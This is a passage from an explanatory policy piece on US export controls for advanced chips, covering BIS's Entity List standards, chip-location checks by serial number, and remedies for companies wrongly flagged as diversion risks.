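An honest buyer needs a way to end a hold. Ownership papers may be enough for a new customer, though a ring can forge them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a better test for a customer that already has chips. BIS would pick some by serial number and require the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They rate the method as highly effective, because a company whose chips are in China would struggle to get them back in time. It would also clear an honest company within days, whoever its directors are. The disruption should be small, since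 data centres swap out faulty chips anyway. The test would need a register of chips and their owners, which does not exist yet.

The legal standard for a listing is lower than the one in the table. BIS needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A history of shared directors might meet that standard, particularly since it covers the risk of future involvement. When BIS published the Affiliates Rule, it also kept the power to list affiliates in which listed parties own less than half, provided it has facts of this kind. Whether a shared director should count as such a fact is a matter of judgement, and the Xiaomi case shows that the evidence in an official file can prove weak when a judge reviews it.

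For prosecutors, a tie can help to show motive or knowledge once they have evidence about the goods.

### What a wrongly flagged company can do

The settlement gave the people on London's list more ways to correct a mistake than a listed company has today, and a company that has only failed a seller's screening has almost none.

| Protection | Entity List | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | A seller's own screening |
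|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | No | Not as a rule; Hesai must now get it before a new decision | Not required |
| Reasons | A short published explanation | The unclassified record can come out in court | Not required |
| Appeal | A written request to the committee that listed the company; very little court review | Federal court | None, though another supplier may agree to sell |
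| Correction | Removal by a published rule | Removal from the published list | At the discretion of the seller and its software vendor |
| Published error rate | None known | None known | None known |

The Entity List's voting rules make errors hard to undo. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. One department's objection could therefore keep a company on the list even if all the others think the listing was a mistake. BIS estimates that a request for removal takes 15 hours to prepare, which seems low for a company that has to prove it has never diverted anything.

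Officials have a good reason not to give advance notice, because a ring that knew a listing was coming would rush to buy as much as it could. They could prevent this by holding shipments on the day they send the notice and giving the company a few weeks to answer. BIS already does something similar with denial orders, which bar a person or company from American exports. Before extending an order to someone connected with the target, it has to notify them and let them respond. The agency gave this as its reason for leaving denial orders out of the Affiliates Rule, so it evidently thinks the procedure is workable.

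Corrections also need to reach everyone who received the original flag. Under the London settlement, people can ask who received their data and what it was. If a screening vendor clears a Malaysian buyer that it had confused with a diverter, its other clients may go on refusing that buyer for years unless the vendor tells them. In the UK and the European Union, a director can ask a vendor what personal data it holds about him, but his company has no such right.

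Recording mistaken suspicions would be the easiest safeguard to add. Avellar and Grunewald propose a standard form on which a seller would confirm that it had checked a customer's ownership and had resolved and documented any red flags. If the form also recorded which tie had raised each flag and what the seller eventually found, BIS could count how often a shared address or a minority stake pointed to an actual problem. The records would need to include orders that sellers refused, because a wrong suspicion is least likely to come to light in those cases. They would also need to keep the entries for companies that were later cleared, which the Justice Department's web page failed to do.
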